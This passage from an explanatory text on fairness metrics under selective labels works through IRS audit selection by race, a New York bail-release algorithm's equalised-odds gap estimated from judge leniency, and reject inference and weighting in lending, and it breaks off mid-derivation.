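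Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, and the IRS audits claimants of any race more often than most other people. But this accounts for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates in the study's main breakdown, while racial differences in audit rates among claimants account for 70 to 73 per cent. Other reasonable breakdowns give figures from 32 to 83 per cent for that second share.

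Deliberate discrimination is unlikely to explain the gap among claimants, because software that doesn't use race selects most of their returns for audit. The gap could still be defensible if Black claimants underreported more tax, so the researchers next examined underreporting, which is unobserved for returns that weren't audited.

### Audit rates at each level of underreporting

To test that explanation, an analyst has to compare Black and non-Black claimants who underreported by similar amounts. Nobody can observe these audit rates directly, but Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability, allows the researchers to calculate them from three quantities they can estimate. For group a and level of underreporting k,

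P(D = 1 | K = k, A = a) = P(K = k | D = 1, A = a) × P(D = 1 | A = a) ÷ P(K = k | A = a)

| Quantity, for each racial group | Place in the formula | Data that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of audited claimants who underreported by k | First factor | Results of ordinary audits |
| Share of all claimants whom the IRS audited | Second factor | All returns and audit records |
| Share of all claimants who underreported by k | Divisor | Random audits |

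Each quantity also requires the race probabilities. The formula is another form of the base-rate identity, with "underreported by k" in place of Y = 1. Its first factor corresponds to precision, its second is the selection rate, and its divisor is the base rate.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that k covers claimants who underreported by $2,000 to $3,000.

| | Black claimants | Non-Black claimants |
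|---|---|---|
| Share of audited claimants in this range | 20% | 20% |
| Overall audit rate | 3% | 1% |
| Share of all claimants in this range | 15% | 10% |
| Audit rate within the range | 0.20 × 3% ÷ 0.15 = 4% | 0.20 × 1% ÷ 0.10 = 2% |

Overall, Black claimants are audited at three times the rate of other claimants, but within this range the rate is twice as high. Differences in underreporting would explain only part of the gap.

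Elzayn and colleagues did this for 11 bins, one for claimants who underreported by less than a dollar and ten of equal size for everyone else. Black claimants were more likely to be in the higher bins, but their estimated audit rate was also higher than that of non-Black claimants within every bin, often by a large margin. The rate in the lowest bin is in effect a false positive rate, since these people owed nothing more. The rates in the other bins are true positive rates for different amounts of underreporting. Both are higher for Black claimants, so the IRS's selection violates equalised odds.

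The results of ordinary audits are an imperfect label, however. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the IRS counts an audit as having changed the return even if it closed the case because the taxpayer didn't reply. IRS research has found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Some of those who didn't reply may have been entitled to everything they claimed, which would place them in too high a bin. If this were true of a quarter of the audited Black claimants in the example, the first factor would fall from 20 to 15 per cent and their audit rate from 4 to 3 per cent. The same correction would raise the audit rate among Black claimants who owed nothing more. Non-response may therefore exaggerate the racial gap in the higher bins and hide part of it in the lowest.

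### How the audit target changes the racial gap

Researchers can also use a random sample to test selection rules that nobody has used, because it has an outcome for every person in it, including those the IRS would not normally choose. Elzayn and colleagues treated the EITC claimants in the random audits as the whole population, ranked them in different ways, and selected from the top until they reached the real audit rate of 1.45 per cent. They then compared the results with the IRS's actual selection. By the probabilistic estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of non-Black claimants.

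| Rule ranks claimants by | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Two of the four rules rank people by actual amounts, which no tax agency could know before an audit, to show what perfect prediction would do. The other two use a machine-learning model trained on the random audits. The IRS audits Black claimants more often than non-Black claimants if it looks for overclaimed refundable credits, and less often if it looks for underreported tax of every kind.

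Suppose one claimant wrongly claims a child and receives $5,000 too much in credits, while another hides business income and underpays by $15,000, of which $3,000 is credits. An audit rule that targets credits would prioritize the first claimant, while one that targets total underreporting would prioritize the second. Credits have a maximum value, but there is no limit on how much income someone can hide.

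The two kinds of mistake are distributed differently by race. The researchers estimate that 27 to 31 per cent of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 15 to 16 per cent of non-Black claimants. One likely reason is that marriage is less common among Black Americans, and someone who lives with an unmarried partner often can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

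The IRS selects EITC returns for audit mainly through the Dependent Database, a program designed to identify people who don't qualify for refundable credits. Its details are confidential, but the simulated rule based on predicted credits produces almost the same racial gap as the real selection. This is good evidence that targeting refundable credits contributes to the gap.

Equalised odds can't be used to decide which target is right. A rule that ranks people by actual amounts selects exactly those above its cutoff, so it satisfies equalised odds if Y = 1 is defined as being above that cutoff. The rules based on actual credits and on actual total underreporting both satisfy it in this way, but the first audits Black claimants almost twice as often as non-Black claimants, and the second audits them less than half as often. Someone has to decide which kind of underreporting matters before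 the metric is useful, just as a health programme has to choose whether to predict patients' spending or their illness.

The choice to predict overclaimed credits explains only part of the gap. If the model predicted them perfectly, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.75 for the actual prediction model and 1.96 for the IRS's own selection. Prediction errors seem to affect Black claimants more. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the claimant, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

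### The price of changing the target

The IRS spends an average of $369.70 in staff time to audit an EITC return with substantial business income, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the IRS selected audits to detect total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits, the share involving such income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent. Elzayn and colleagues find that the extra underreporting detected would far exceed the extra cost.

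That is a strong argument if the IRS can hire more auditors, but a weaker one if it can't. The figures imply that an average audit would cost about $345 in staff time under the total-underreporting rule, instead of $33 under the credit rule, and would find about $4,200 more underreported tax. But the amount found per dollar of staff time would fall from about $180 to about $30. With a fixed budget, the IRS would have to conduct far fewer audits and would probably find less underreporting in total. The amounts of underreported tax are those that auditors recommend, before any appeals or collection.

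A smaller audit programme might still be fairer. It would spare many low-income families a frozen refund, and a dollar of unpaid business tax costs the government as much as a dollar of overclaimed credit. The argument for the current target is that about a quarter of EITC payments are improper and checks by letter are cheap. Congress requires the IRS to measure improper payments, but does not require it to prioritise them when choosing whom to audit.

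### What random audits miss

Both the Bayes' rule calculation and the simulated rules treat the random audit results as the truth. But even an auditor who examines nearly every line can miss income that left no paper trail. The IRS tries to correct for this with a statistical adjustment based on differences between examiners. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the adjustment raises estimated underreporting of individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For people who run their own businesses, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion.

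The adjustment is uncertain, and the IRS can't check it by auditing the same taxpayer twice. If every examiner misses a form of evasion, comparing them can't reveal it, and if some examiners wrongly find evasion, the adjustment may spread their mistake to other cases.

Elzayn and colleagues expect missed underreporting to matter less for EITC claimants, because the known weaknesses of random audits mostly concern people with very high incomes. But many of the claimants who underreport most have business income, which auditors often miss. If the income they miss follows the same racial pattern as the income they find, the simulations understate how much a rule aimed at total underreporting would shift audits towards non-Black claimants. If auditors miss more business income among Black claimants, the shift would be smaller.

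Random audits are also expensive, because examiners review many returns that raise no suspicion. In 2014 only about 2 per cent of audits were random.

### The IRS's response

In May 2023, the IRS commissioner acknowledged racial disparities in how the agency selects Earned Income Tax Credit returns for audit. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed the agency's response in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). It found that the IRS had introduced a new scoring model within the Dependent Database and begun work on two pilot models, but had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparities.

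The IRS had also cut the number of EITC audits it started by 53 per cent in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521. A cut like this reduces the racial gap in percentage points without making selection more even. If the same percentage cut had applied equally to both groups in 2014, the audit rates would have fallen from 3.00 and 1.04 per cent to about 1.41 and 0.49. The gap would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to face an audit.

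One pilot uses machine learning to find claimants who don't qualify for refundable credits. It may reduce the part of the gap that comes from prediction errors, but it keeps the target that produced a gap of 1.08 points even with perfect prediction. The other pilot looks for questionable business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or other refundable credits, which moves towards the alternative target. It is a limited test of that target because the audits are by letter and cover expenses, while some of the largest underreporting comes from income that people leave out altogether.

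Neither pilot had produced results when TIGTA reported in May 2025. The IRS had started the business-expenses pilot in August 2024 and expected preliminary findings in June 2025. It planned to start the credit-eligibility pilot in fiscal year 2025 and expected results about a year later. The IRS believed that prioritizing larger businesses might reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those eligible for audit.

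IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, regardless of race. This is close to equalised odds, which the Bayes' rule method tests directly. But the IRS planned only to estimate the racial make-up of the people it audited, using names and addresses. With those estimates it could compare selection rates by race, but not among people who underreported by similar amounts. TIGTA thought it unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race among all EITC claimants. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

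The IRS judges the Dependent Database mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue, which is roughly one minus precision. This rate can be misleading because unanswered letters count as changes, so a program that selects people who tend not to reply will look accurate. The IRS uses past results to plan new audits, so it could then select more of the same people. GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate the rate without unanswered audits, and in January 2025 the IRS said it would do so at a review that June.

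### The random-audit programme after the cuts

The IRS now collects much less of the data needed to test its own fairness standard. Mainly to save money, it cut the number of returns selected for random audit from about 14,200 for tax year 2015 to 3,400 for 2016. It selected 8,000 for 2019, 1,500 for 2020 and 4,000 for 2021, and officials expected the number to stay at 4,000. According to GAO, these random audits used to include more than 2,500 EITC returns a year and now include fewer than 500. A simulated rule that audits 1.45 per cent of claimants would select about seven returns from a sample of 500, far too few to compare by race.

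The IRS now uses machine-learning models to select returns for the remaining audits, so many of these audits are no longer random in the same sense. It draws one sample of 1,500 returns at random from groups that cover the whole population, with more attention to new kinds of noncompliance, and another of 2,500 from returns that the models expect to produce a large change in tax. An analyst could repeat Elzayn and colleagues' work on the first sample by weighting each return to account for its chance of selection. The second sample has selective labels, as ordinary audits do. The IRS is also exploring ways to add ordinary audits to its research data, which would provide more data but require further assumptions about the people it never audits.

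By May 2025, the IRS had paused its work on a process for validating the sampling models because of other priorities, according to a status update to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The agency planned to use a new method to estimate what auditors miss, in a publication due in summer 2026.

In *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress that the IRS had lost 19 per cent of its staff by October 2025, and that a quarter of its revenue agents had left between January and May of that year. Its research and analytics unit, which runs the random audits, lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to a GAO audit covered by The Washington Times (2026).

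Barry Johnson, who set up the IRS's current research programme, says it is still in force. But after congressional hearings in spring 2026, he noted in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency had not yet published the estimates of unpaid tax it had scheduled for autumn 2025. At the hearings, Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, had questioned whether the estimates were useful and said he was reviewing the data and methods. The latest published projections, for tax year 2022, still rely on random audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

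## Bail decisions in New York City

Unlike the IRS, which can audit a random sample of taxpayers, judges can't release a random sample of defendants to see who would return to court. Researchers who study bail have instead used the partly random assignment of cases to judges. In a 2021 study, Arnold and colleagues used it to estimate how far an algorithm that recommends whom to release departs from equalised odds, even though nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved.

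### Why only released defendants have labels

In New York City, a judge decides on bail at an arraignment, a hearing soon after the arrest that usually lasts a few minutes. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, set an amount of money as a condition of release, or refuse bail. The law is meant to release most people while limiting pretrial misconduct, which Arnold and colleagues define as missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Defendants who stay in jail, because the judge refused bail or they couldn't pay it, have no chance to do either, so their cases have no label. The data cover 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between November 2008 and November 2013. The defendant was released in 434,201 cases (73 per cent), and the other 160,985 have no label.

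Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) described this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail to illustrate it. They wanted to know whether algorithms make better decisions than people, but the outcomes in the data depend on decisions people have already made. For example, two defendants might have identical records, but one comes to court with an employer who vouches for him. The judge releases that one and detains the other. The data then contain an outcome only for the safer defendant, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk for people with that record, and a test on the same data won't reveal the error.

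The same researchers returned to the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018). Using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, they found that an algorithm could predict misconduct better than judges do and also reduce racial disparities. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) discusses newer methods for dealing with the problem and notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

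### Four unknown averages

Arnold and colleagues tested a research model that they trained on released defendants. It combines many small decision trees, with later trees fitted mainly to the cases that earlier ones predicted worst. Its 38 inputs include the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race, ethnicity or gender. It recommends release for everyone whose predicted risk is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that the model would release 73 per cent of defendants, the same share as the judges released.

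Here D = 1 means that the judge released the defendant, and T = 1 means that the algorithm recommends release. Y = 1 means that the defendant would commit misconduct if released, so Y is a potential outcome that exists even for people in jail. Equalised odds requires equal release rates for white and Black defendants who have the same Y. Within each race, the two release rates are

release rate among people who would commit misconduct = ρ ÷ μ

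release rate among people who would not = (r − ρ) ÷ (1 − μ)

where

- μ is the base rate, the share of the group that would commit misconduct if judges released everyone;
- ρ is the share of the group that would commit misconduct and that the algorithm recommends for release;
- r is the share of the group that the algorithm recommends for release.

The researchers can count r directly because the algorithm can score detained defendants too. That leaves four unknown averages, μ and ρ for each race.

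When Arnold and colleagues studied the judges' own decisions, they needed only the two base rates, because the records show ρ for decisions judges actually made.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If cases were assigned to judges at random and one judge released every defendant, that judge's cases would reveal all four averages. No judge releases everyone, but some are much more lenient than others, and the pattern across judges suggests what the averages would be for a judge who did.

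Suppose three judges hear comparable groups of white defendants.

| | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 70% | 26% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 29% |
| Judge 3 | 90% | 32% |
| Extrapolation | 100% | 35% |

In these invented figures, the misconduct rate rises by 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, as one would expect if lenient judges release riskier people. A straight line through the three judges' figures reaches 35 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent, which is the estimate of μ. To estimate ρ, the analyst draws a second line through the share of each judge's released defendants who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm would also have released. The analyst draws a separate pair of lines for each race.

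Arnold and colleagues did this with all 268 judges. Their preferred method, local linear regression, gives the most weight to judges whose release rates are closest to 100 per cent, so the fitted line can be curved.

The method allows for disagreement among judges about who is risky. Many studies that compare judges assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. Tests on the New York data firmly reject that assumption, because judges with similar release rates have quite different misconduct rates among the people they release.

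### The gap between white and Black defendants

The first two rows of the table are the published estimates. The third row follows from the overall release rate of 73 per cent and the published 10.4-point gap in recommended release rates. The last two rows are calculated with the formulas.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct and recommended for release (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
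| Recommended for release (r) | 78.4% | 68.0% |
| Release rate among people who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Release rate among people who would not | 85% | 83% |

Arnold and colleagues combine the last two rows into one number:

overall gap = m × (gap among people who would commit misconduct) + (1 − m) × (gap among people who would not)

Here m is the misconduct rate for both races together, about 39 per cent. The rounded figures give 0.39 × 16.5 + 0.61 × 2.5 = 8.0 percentage points, and the published result is 7.9. This is about three quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points, so differences in misconduct explain about the other quarter. A simpler model, with inputs based on those of a risk tool that many American courts use, has a gap of 6.7 points.

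The judges did better than the algorithm on this measure, with a gap of 4.2 points by the same extrapolation, after adjustment for court and time. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that an algorithm can reduce racial disparities, but this one, which had to match the judges' release rate and had no access to defendants' race, would probably have widened the gap.

Most of the algorithm's gap comes from people who would commit misconduct. If good conduct qualifies someone for release, equal opportunity compares only the people who would behave well. The gap among them is 2.5 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The algorithm therefore comes close to satisfying equal opportunity but clearly violates equalised odds.

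The algorithm would release about two thirds of the white defendants who would commit misconduct but only half of the Black ones. Equalised odds is the better test here because, if so many of these defendants are to be released, the rates should be equal for both groups. A defender of the algorithm could reply that people who would miss court or commit a crime have no claim to release, but misconduct includes a single missed court date.

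### Random assignment

A supervising judge in each of the five county courthouses schedules judges for day and night shifts. Most defendants appear soon after their arrest, and a coordinator spreads cases across the open courtrooms, so police and lawyers can hardly predict which judge will hear a case. But judges can ask for particular shifts, so Arnold and colleagues compare judges only with others who worked in the same courtroom and shift on the same weekday of the same month.

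If assignment is random within these cells, defendants' characteristics shouldn't predict how lenient their judges are. A joint test of this gives p-values of 0.11 for all defendants, 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants. All are above the usual cutoff of 0.05, though two are fairly close. The differences in leniency are tiny. For example, Black defendants with a recent rearrest were assigned judges whose release rates were 0.04 percentage points lower.

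The method also requires that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. If lenient judges also explained court dates more clearly, the people they released would commit less misconduct, and the extrapolated misconduct rate would be too low. Nobody can fully test this assumption, but it is plausible because bail judges make only this decision, and other judges handle the trial and the sentence.

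Adjusting for court and time also requires assuming that a busy courtroom or a bad month shifts every judge's rates by the same amount. When Arnold and colleagues relaxed this assumption, the estimated gap stayed about the same, but the estimate became too imprecise to rule out zero.

### Judges who release nearly everyone

Extrapolation is safest over a short distance. In the invented example, Judge 3 releases 90 per cent of defendants, and 32 per cent of those released commit misconduct, which is 28.8 per cent of all the judge's defendants. If none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, μ is 28.8 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 38.8 per cent. Calculating these bounds doesn't require fitting a line, and the gap between them equals the share of defendants the judge detains.

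Some New York judges release 85 per cent or more of defendants. Hardly any judge grants bail in cases such as murder, kidnapping or arson, so the data contain almost no information about what those defendants would do if released. But these cases make up only about 0.8 per cent of the sample, so they can't change the averages much.

With data from all judges, the bounds on μ are 20.4 to 43.7 per cent for white defendants and 23.1 to 53.6 per cent for Black defendants. These bounds are too wide to show which group has the higher base rate. Using data only from lenient judges narrows them considerably. For the judges' own decisions, the racial gap is between 2 and 9 points based on judges with release rates around 80 per cent, and between 4 and 7 points based on those with rates around 90 per cent. Both ranges are above zero, so the direction of the judges' gap doesn't depend on how the line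 is drawn. Bounds for the algorithm would probably be wider, because its ρ is also unknown.

### The shape of the line

Arnold and colleagues repeated the analysis of the algorithm with a straight line and with a quadratic curve. The fourth and fifth rows below show the results of applying the formulas to their estimates.

| | Straight line | Quadratic | Local linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ, white and Black | 33.8%, 40.0% | 31.9%, 39.4% | 34.6%, 43.6% |
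| ρ, white and Black | 20.7%, 20.2% | 21.5%, 16.0% | 22.6%, 21.3% |
| Published overall gap | 8.6 points | 8.0 points | 7.9 points |
| Gap among people who would commit misconduct | 10.7 points | 26.8 points | 16.5 points |
| Gap among people who would not | 7.5 points | −2.3 points | 2.5 points |

The choice of curve hardly changes the overall gap, but it changes the gap's two parts a great deal. Among people who would behave well, the algorithm slightly favours Black defendants under the quadratic curve but clearly disadvantages them under the straight line. The figures of 65 and 49 per cent are therefore much less certain than the 7.9 points.

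The overall gap is stable partly because two effects of ρ nearly cancel in the weighted average. Raising ρ for one race raises its release rate among people who would commit misconduct and lowers it among people who would not. If μ were the same for both races, these effects would cancel exactly, and the overall gap would equal the difference in r for any value of ρ. With the preferred estimates, a 1-point error in ρ for white defendants changes their release rate among people who would commit misconduct by 2.9 points but the overall gap by only 0.2 points. An overall gap of zero also wouldn't prove equalised odds, because a gap in favour of white defendants in one outcome group could offset a gap in favour of Black defendants in the other.

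In their study of judges, Arnold and colleagues checked the extrapolation by predicting each defendant's misconduct from the case records, which exist for detained people too. They then hid the predictions for detained defendants, extrapolated from the released defendants as before, and compared the results with the true average predictions for all defendants. The local linear estimates were close, although the 95 per cent interval for white defendants narrowly missed the true value. This is reassuring about risks that appear in the records, but the check can't cover what a judge notices in the courtroom but the records omit.

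### Rearrest as part of misconduct

About 72 per cent of the released defendants who committed misconduct were rearrested, including 22 per cent who also missed a court date. The other 28 per cent only missed court. Under New York law, unlike in most states, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't appear, so the researchers' main label covers more than the risk judges were supposed to assess.

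Rearrest is also a faulty measure of new crime, because it depends on whom the police arrest. If the police more readily arrest Black defendants who offend, the estimated μ for Black defendants is too high, and the study of judges tends to understate the gap. When Arnold and colleagues counted only missed court dates, they found a similar gap in the judges' decisions.

### The estimate from released defendants alone

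Arnold and colleagues also calculated the algorithm's gap using only released defendants. The result was about 6.7 points, which was 1.2 points lower than the corrected estimate. That difference was borderline statistically significant. They concluded that selective labels caused little bias in this setting.

The council's gap among contacted households was zero whatever the true gap was, because the council was testing the rule that had selected those households. In New York City, judges chose which defendants to release, but the researchers tested an algorithm that would have detained some of those released.

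The bias in each release rate depends on how closely the judges and the algorithm agree. Among people of one race with the same Y,

naive rate = true rate × (judges' release rate for people the algorithm would release) ÷ (judges' release rate for everyone)

Among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm's true release rates are 65 per cent for white defendants and 49 per cent for Black defendants. Suppose judges had released 60 per cent of the white defendants in this group regardless of the algorithm's recommendation, but 70 per cent of the Black defendants whom the algorithm would release and 30 per cent of the other Black defendants. The naive rate would still be 65 per cent for white defendants, but it would be 69 per cent for Black defendants. The algorithm would appear to favour Black defendants in this group, even though its true release rate for them is 16 points lower.

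People and algorithms may not agree to the same extent about both groups. Arnold and colleagues note that a naive estimate is correct only under strong conditions that are unlikely to hold in practice. The New York data also have labels for 73 per cent of cases, whereas the council has them for 20 per cent of households and the IRS for fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary returns. The small bias applies to the overall gap, in which errors partly cancel. An organisation that reports only the true positive rate doesn't benefit from this cancellation.

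### An algorithm without the gap

A follow-up paper, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), used the same approach to remove the disparity. The figures below come from their 2024 draft, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, which covers 567,687 cases and 265 judges.

The researchers also studied a simpler kind of algorithm, a linear risk score, which multiplies each of 12 facts about the defendant and the case by a weight and adds the results. A conventional score of this kind, trained on released defendants, was 2.5 percentage points (8 per cent) higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. When they counted only missed court dates, the gap was 1.1 points, which is roughly the same in proportion because only about half of the people who commit misconduct miss a court date.

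Because the score is a sum, so is the gap:

gap in score = sum over all inputs of (racial difference in the input at equal misconduct potential × weight of the input)

Suppose that, among defendants with the same misconduct potential, Black defendants are 8 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction, and that a conviction adds 0.10 to the score. This input then contributes 0.8 percentage points to the gap. Past bias in policing or prosecution could produce such a difference. In the real data, all 12 inputs differed by race among defendants with the same misconduct potential, and nearly all raised the scores of Black defendants.

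The remedy has three steps:

1. Estimate the racial difference in each input at equal misconduct potential, by extrapolating across judges.
2. Subtract that difference from the input for every Black defendant. In the example, a conviction would count as 0.92 instead of 1.
3. Calculate new weights from the adjusted inputs, using averages corrected for the missing labels.

The gap in average scores then disappears if the first-step estimates are right. The new score's mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, was 12.1 per cent lower than the conventional score's. The researchers call this a rare "free lunch". But correcting for missing labels without removing the racial gap would have reduced the error by about 12.5 per cent. Removing the gap therefore made the score slightly less accurate, but by less than the correction improved it.

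The researchers also built the adjusted score from released defendants alone, and the remaining gap was only 0.2 points. They take this to suggest that organisations without randomly assigned decision-makers can use the method too. But it worked in New York because selective labels caused little bias there, and an organisation without such decision-makers would find it hard to check whether its own data has equally little bias.

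The adjustment raises a legal difficulty because it uses race explicitly. A Black and a white defendant with identical records would get different scores, which could count as disparate treatment, meaning intentional unequal treatment. Leaving the score unadjusted could count as disparate impact, because equally risky Black and white defendants get different scores on average. Arnold and colleagues describe the legal status of their algorithms as unclear.

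One of their alternatives looks easier to defend. It leaves the inputs unchanged and uses weights chosen so that the racial differences cancel out, so people with identical records get identical scores. Its accuracy was similar. But the designers would still have used race to choose the weights, and a court might object to that too.

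## Loan applicants who were turned down

A lender that scores every application with one model can't use the method researchers applied to New York bail, which compared strict and lenient judges to extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Lenders usually predict whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid and treat those predictions as outcomes, which credit analysts call reject inference. This lets a lender calculate equal opportunity and equalised odds, but the result depends on predictions about people who never borrowed.

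### Filling in the missing repayments

The lender starts with its borrowers and fits a model that relates repayment to the facts on the application, such as income and credit history. It then applies the model to the rejected applicants, which gives each of them a probability of repaying. The sum of these probabilities estimates how many of them would have repaid, so

estimated true positive rate = borrowers who repaid ÷ (borrowers who repaid + sum of predicted probabilities among the rejected).

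In the loan example, 28 orange borrowers repaid and the lender rejected 24 orange applicants. If the model's average probability for those 24 is 0.50, their probabilities sum to 12 and the estimate is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70, which is correct. If the average is 0.75, the sum is 18 and the estimate falls to 28 ÷ 46 = 0.61.

The lender can use the same predictions to evaluate a rule that nobody has used. Its looser rule would have approved ten of the 24 rejected orange applicants, and the records are consistent with a true positive rate anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95. If the predicted probabilities of those ten add up to 7, the estimate is 35 ÷ 40 = 0.88, but narrowing the range to a single number depends entirely on assumptions.

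### Two assumptions that pull against each other

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, state the two conditions that make the predictions valid:

- Among applicants with the same recorded features, acceptance is unrelated to repayment.
- Applicants with every combination of features have some chance of acceptance.

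Statisticians call the first selection on observables and the second positivity, or overlap.

The first condition fails when a loan officer knows something that the records omit. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. The officer talks to each of them, learns that some are about to lose their jobs, and accepts 60, of whom 54 repay. Of the 40 she rejects, 24 would have repaid. A model fitted to the borrowers predicts the same 90 per cent repayment rate for the rejected applicants, which means 36 of the 40 would have repaid. The true positive rate for these applicants is 54 ÷ 78, or 69 per cent, but the estimate is 54 ÷ 90, or 60 per cent, so the lender appears to have rejected more good customers than it did.

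As with bail, testing the model only on people with known outcomes won't reveal the error. The error can also be in the opposite direction. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* points out that applicants also have private information, which may affect whether they accept a bank's terms. If the safest customers tend to find better offers elsewhere, the people without loans are better risks than their records suggest.

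A strict cutoff breaks the second condition. A lender that never lends to anyone with a score below 600 has no borrowers in that range, so its model must extrapolate from people with higher scores. This lender does satisfy the first condition, because the score alone determines who gets a loan. Giving loan officers discretion creates some borrowers below 600, but it also lets the officers' private information affect who gets a loan. Changes that help a lender meet one condition therefore tend to make the other harder to meet.

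### An experiment with Australian loan applications

Coston and colleagues compared two ways of filling in outcomes. Reject inference by extrapolation keeps the real outcomes of borrowers and uses predictions only for everyone else. Interpolation and extrapolation uses predictions for everyone, including borrowers. A borrower who repaid counts as 1 under the first method but might count as 0.97 under the second. Whether a particular borrower repays is partly luck, and the second method replaces the observed outcome with an estimate of the underlying risk. If the predictions were perfect, the researchers' guarantees for fully labelled data would also apply to the second method.

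The data came from Commonwealth Bank of Australia and covered 7,414 personal loan applications between July 2017 and July 2019, a 2 per cent sample of applications from people new to the bank. The median loan was 10,000 Australian dollars. The bank funded 44.9 per cent of the applications, and 2.0 per cent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. People from socioeconomically disadvantaged regions made 21.7 per cent of the applications and received 19.7 per cent of the funded loans.

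Nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. They fitted one model to the bank's funding decisions and another to defaults, then used both to generate an artificial decision and outcome for each applicant. They hid the outcomes of applicants who were turned down in the simulation, trained credit models on the rest, and checked those models against the simulated outcomes of all applicants.

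Coston and colleagues measured fairness as the gap in average predicted default risk between disadvantaged and other regions, which is related to demographic parity. They used a method called FaiRS, which searches models about as accurate as a benchmark for the one with the smallest gap. With filled-in outcomes, FaiRS found models with smaller gaps than the benchmarks and similar accuracy. These models also ranked applicants by risk better than every model trained on funded loans alone, and only one of the models trained on funded loans had a smaller gap. Testing the same models on funded applicants only understated the gap for every method and overstated the accuracy of the models trained on funded loans.

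A bank could easily avoid part of that error by calculating the gap in average predictions for everyone who applied. The bank needs outcomes only to train the model and measure its accuracy.

The experiment is good evidence that filling in outcomes works when the two assumptions hold, but it can't show that they hold at a real bank. The artificial outcomes depend only on recorded features, so private information could not affect them. Defaults are also probably far more common in the simulation than in the bank's records, because the researchers removed many of the repaid loans before fitting the default model. A default within five months is also only a proxy for failing to repay a loan that may run for years.

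### Weighting borrowers instead of predicting

Inverse probability weighting uses the same two assumptions but doesn't predict anyone's repayment. It counts each borrower several times, to stand in for similar people whom the lender rejected. If the lender accepts one in four applicants of a certain kind, each borrower of that kind counts as four applicants. In general, the weight is 1 divided by the probability of acceptance, and

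estimated true positive rate = borrowers who repaid ÷ sum of the weights of borrowers who repaid.

Suppose a group contains 100 applicants with long credit histories and 100 with short ones. The lender accepts 80 of the first kind, of whom 72 repay, and 5 of the second kind, of whom 3 repay. The weights are 1.25 and 20, so the estimated number of repayers is 72 × 1.25 + 3 × 20 = 150. The lender accepted 75 of them, so the estimated true positive rate is 50 per cent.

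That estimate depends heavily on five people. The estimate would be 45 per cent if one more borrower with a short history had repaid, and 57 per cent if one fewer had. A borrower's weight grows without limit as the probability of acceptance approaches zero, and when the probability is zero, there are no borrowers to weight.

On the same data, a prediction model is steadier than weighting only if it uses data from applicants with long histories to predict outcomes for those with short ones, which means assuming that the two groups behave in related ways. If it treats short histories as a separate category, it gives exactly the same estimate as weighting, because both rely on the same three repayments out of five. The shortage of data is easier to see with weighting than with a prediction model.

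The instability can differ between groups. In a simulated lending market, Valdrighi and colleagues tracked the largest weight for each group as an algorithm learned whom to accept. Each weight measures how much more common a kind of applicant is among the rejected than among the accepted. When nothing in the algorithm discouraged large weights, the maximum rose above 150 for the disadvantaged group and to about 10 for the other. Weighting is therefore least reliable for the group the lender accepts least often, which is usually the group auditors worry about most.

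### How prediction errors distort the true positive rate

Valdrighi and colleagues work out exactly what happens to the true positive rate when the filled-in outcomes are wrong. For one group, let

- b be the true base rate, the share of applicants who would repay;
- r be the rejection rate;
- e be the model's average error on rejected applicants, meaning the share it predicts would repay minus the share who really would.

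The model changes nothing for accepted applicants, whose outcomes are real. It adds r × e to the share of the group that counts as repayers, so the recorded base rate is b + re. The number of true positives stays the same, so the correction factor is the true base rate divided by the recorded one, as it was for the council's referrals:
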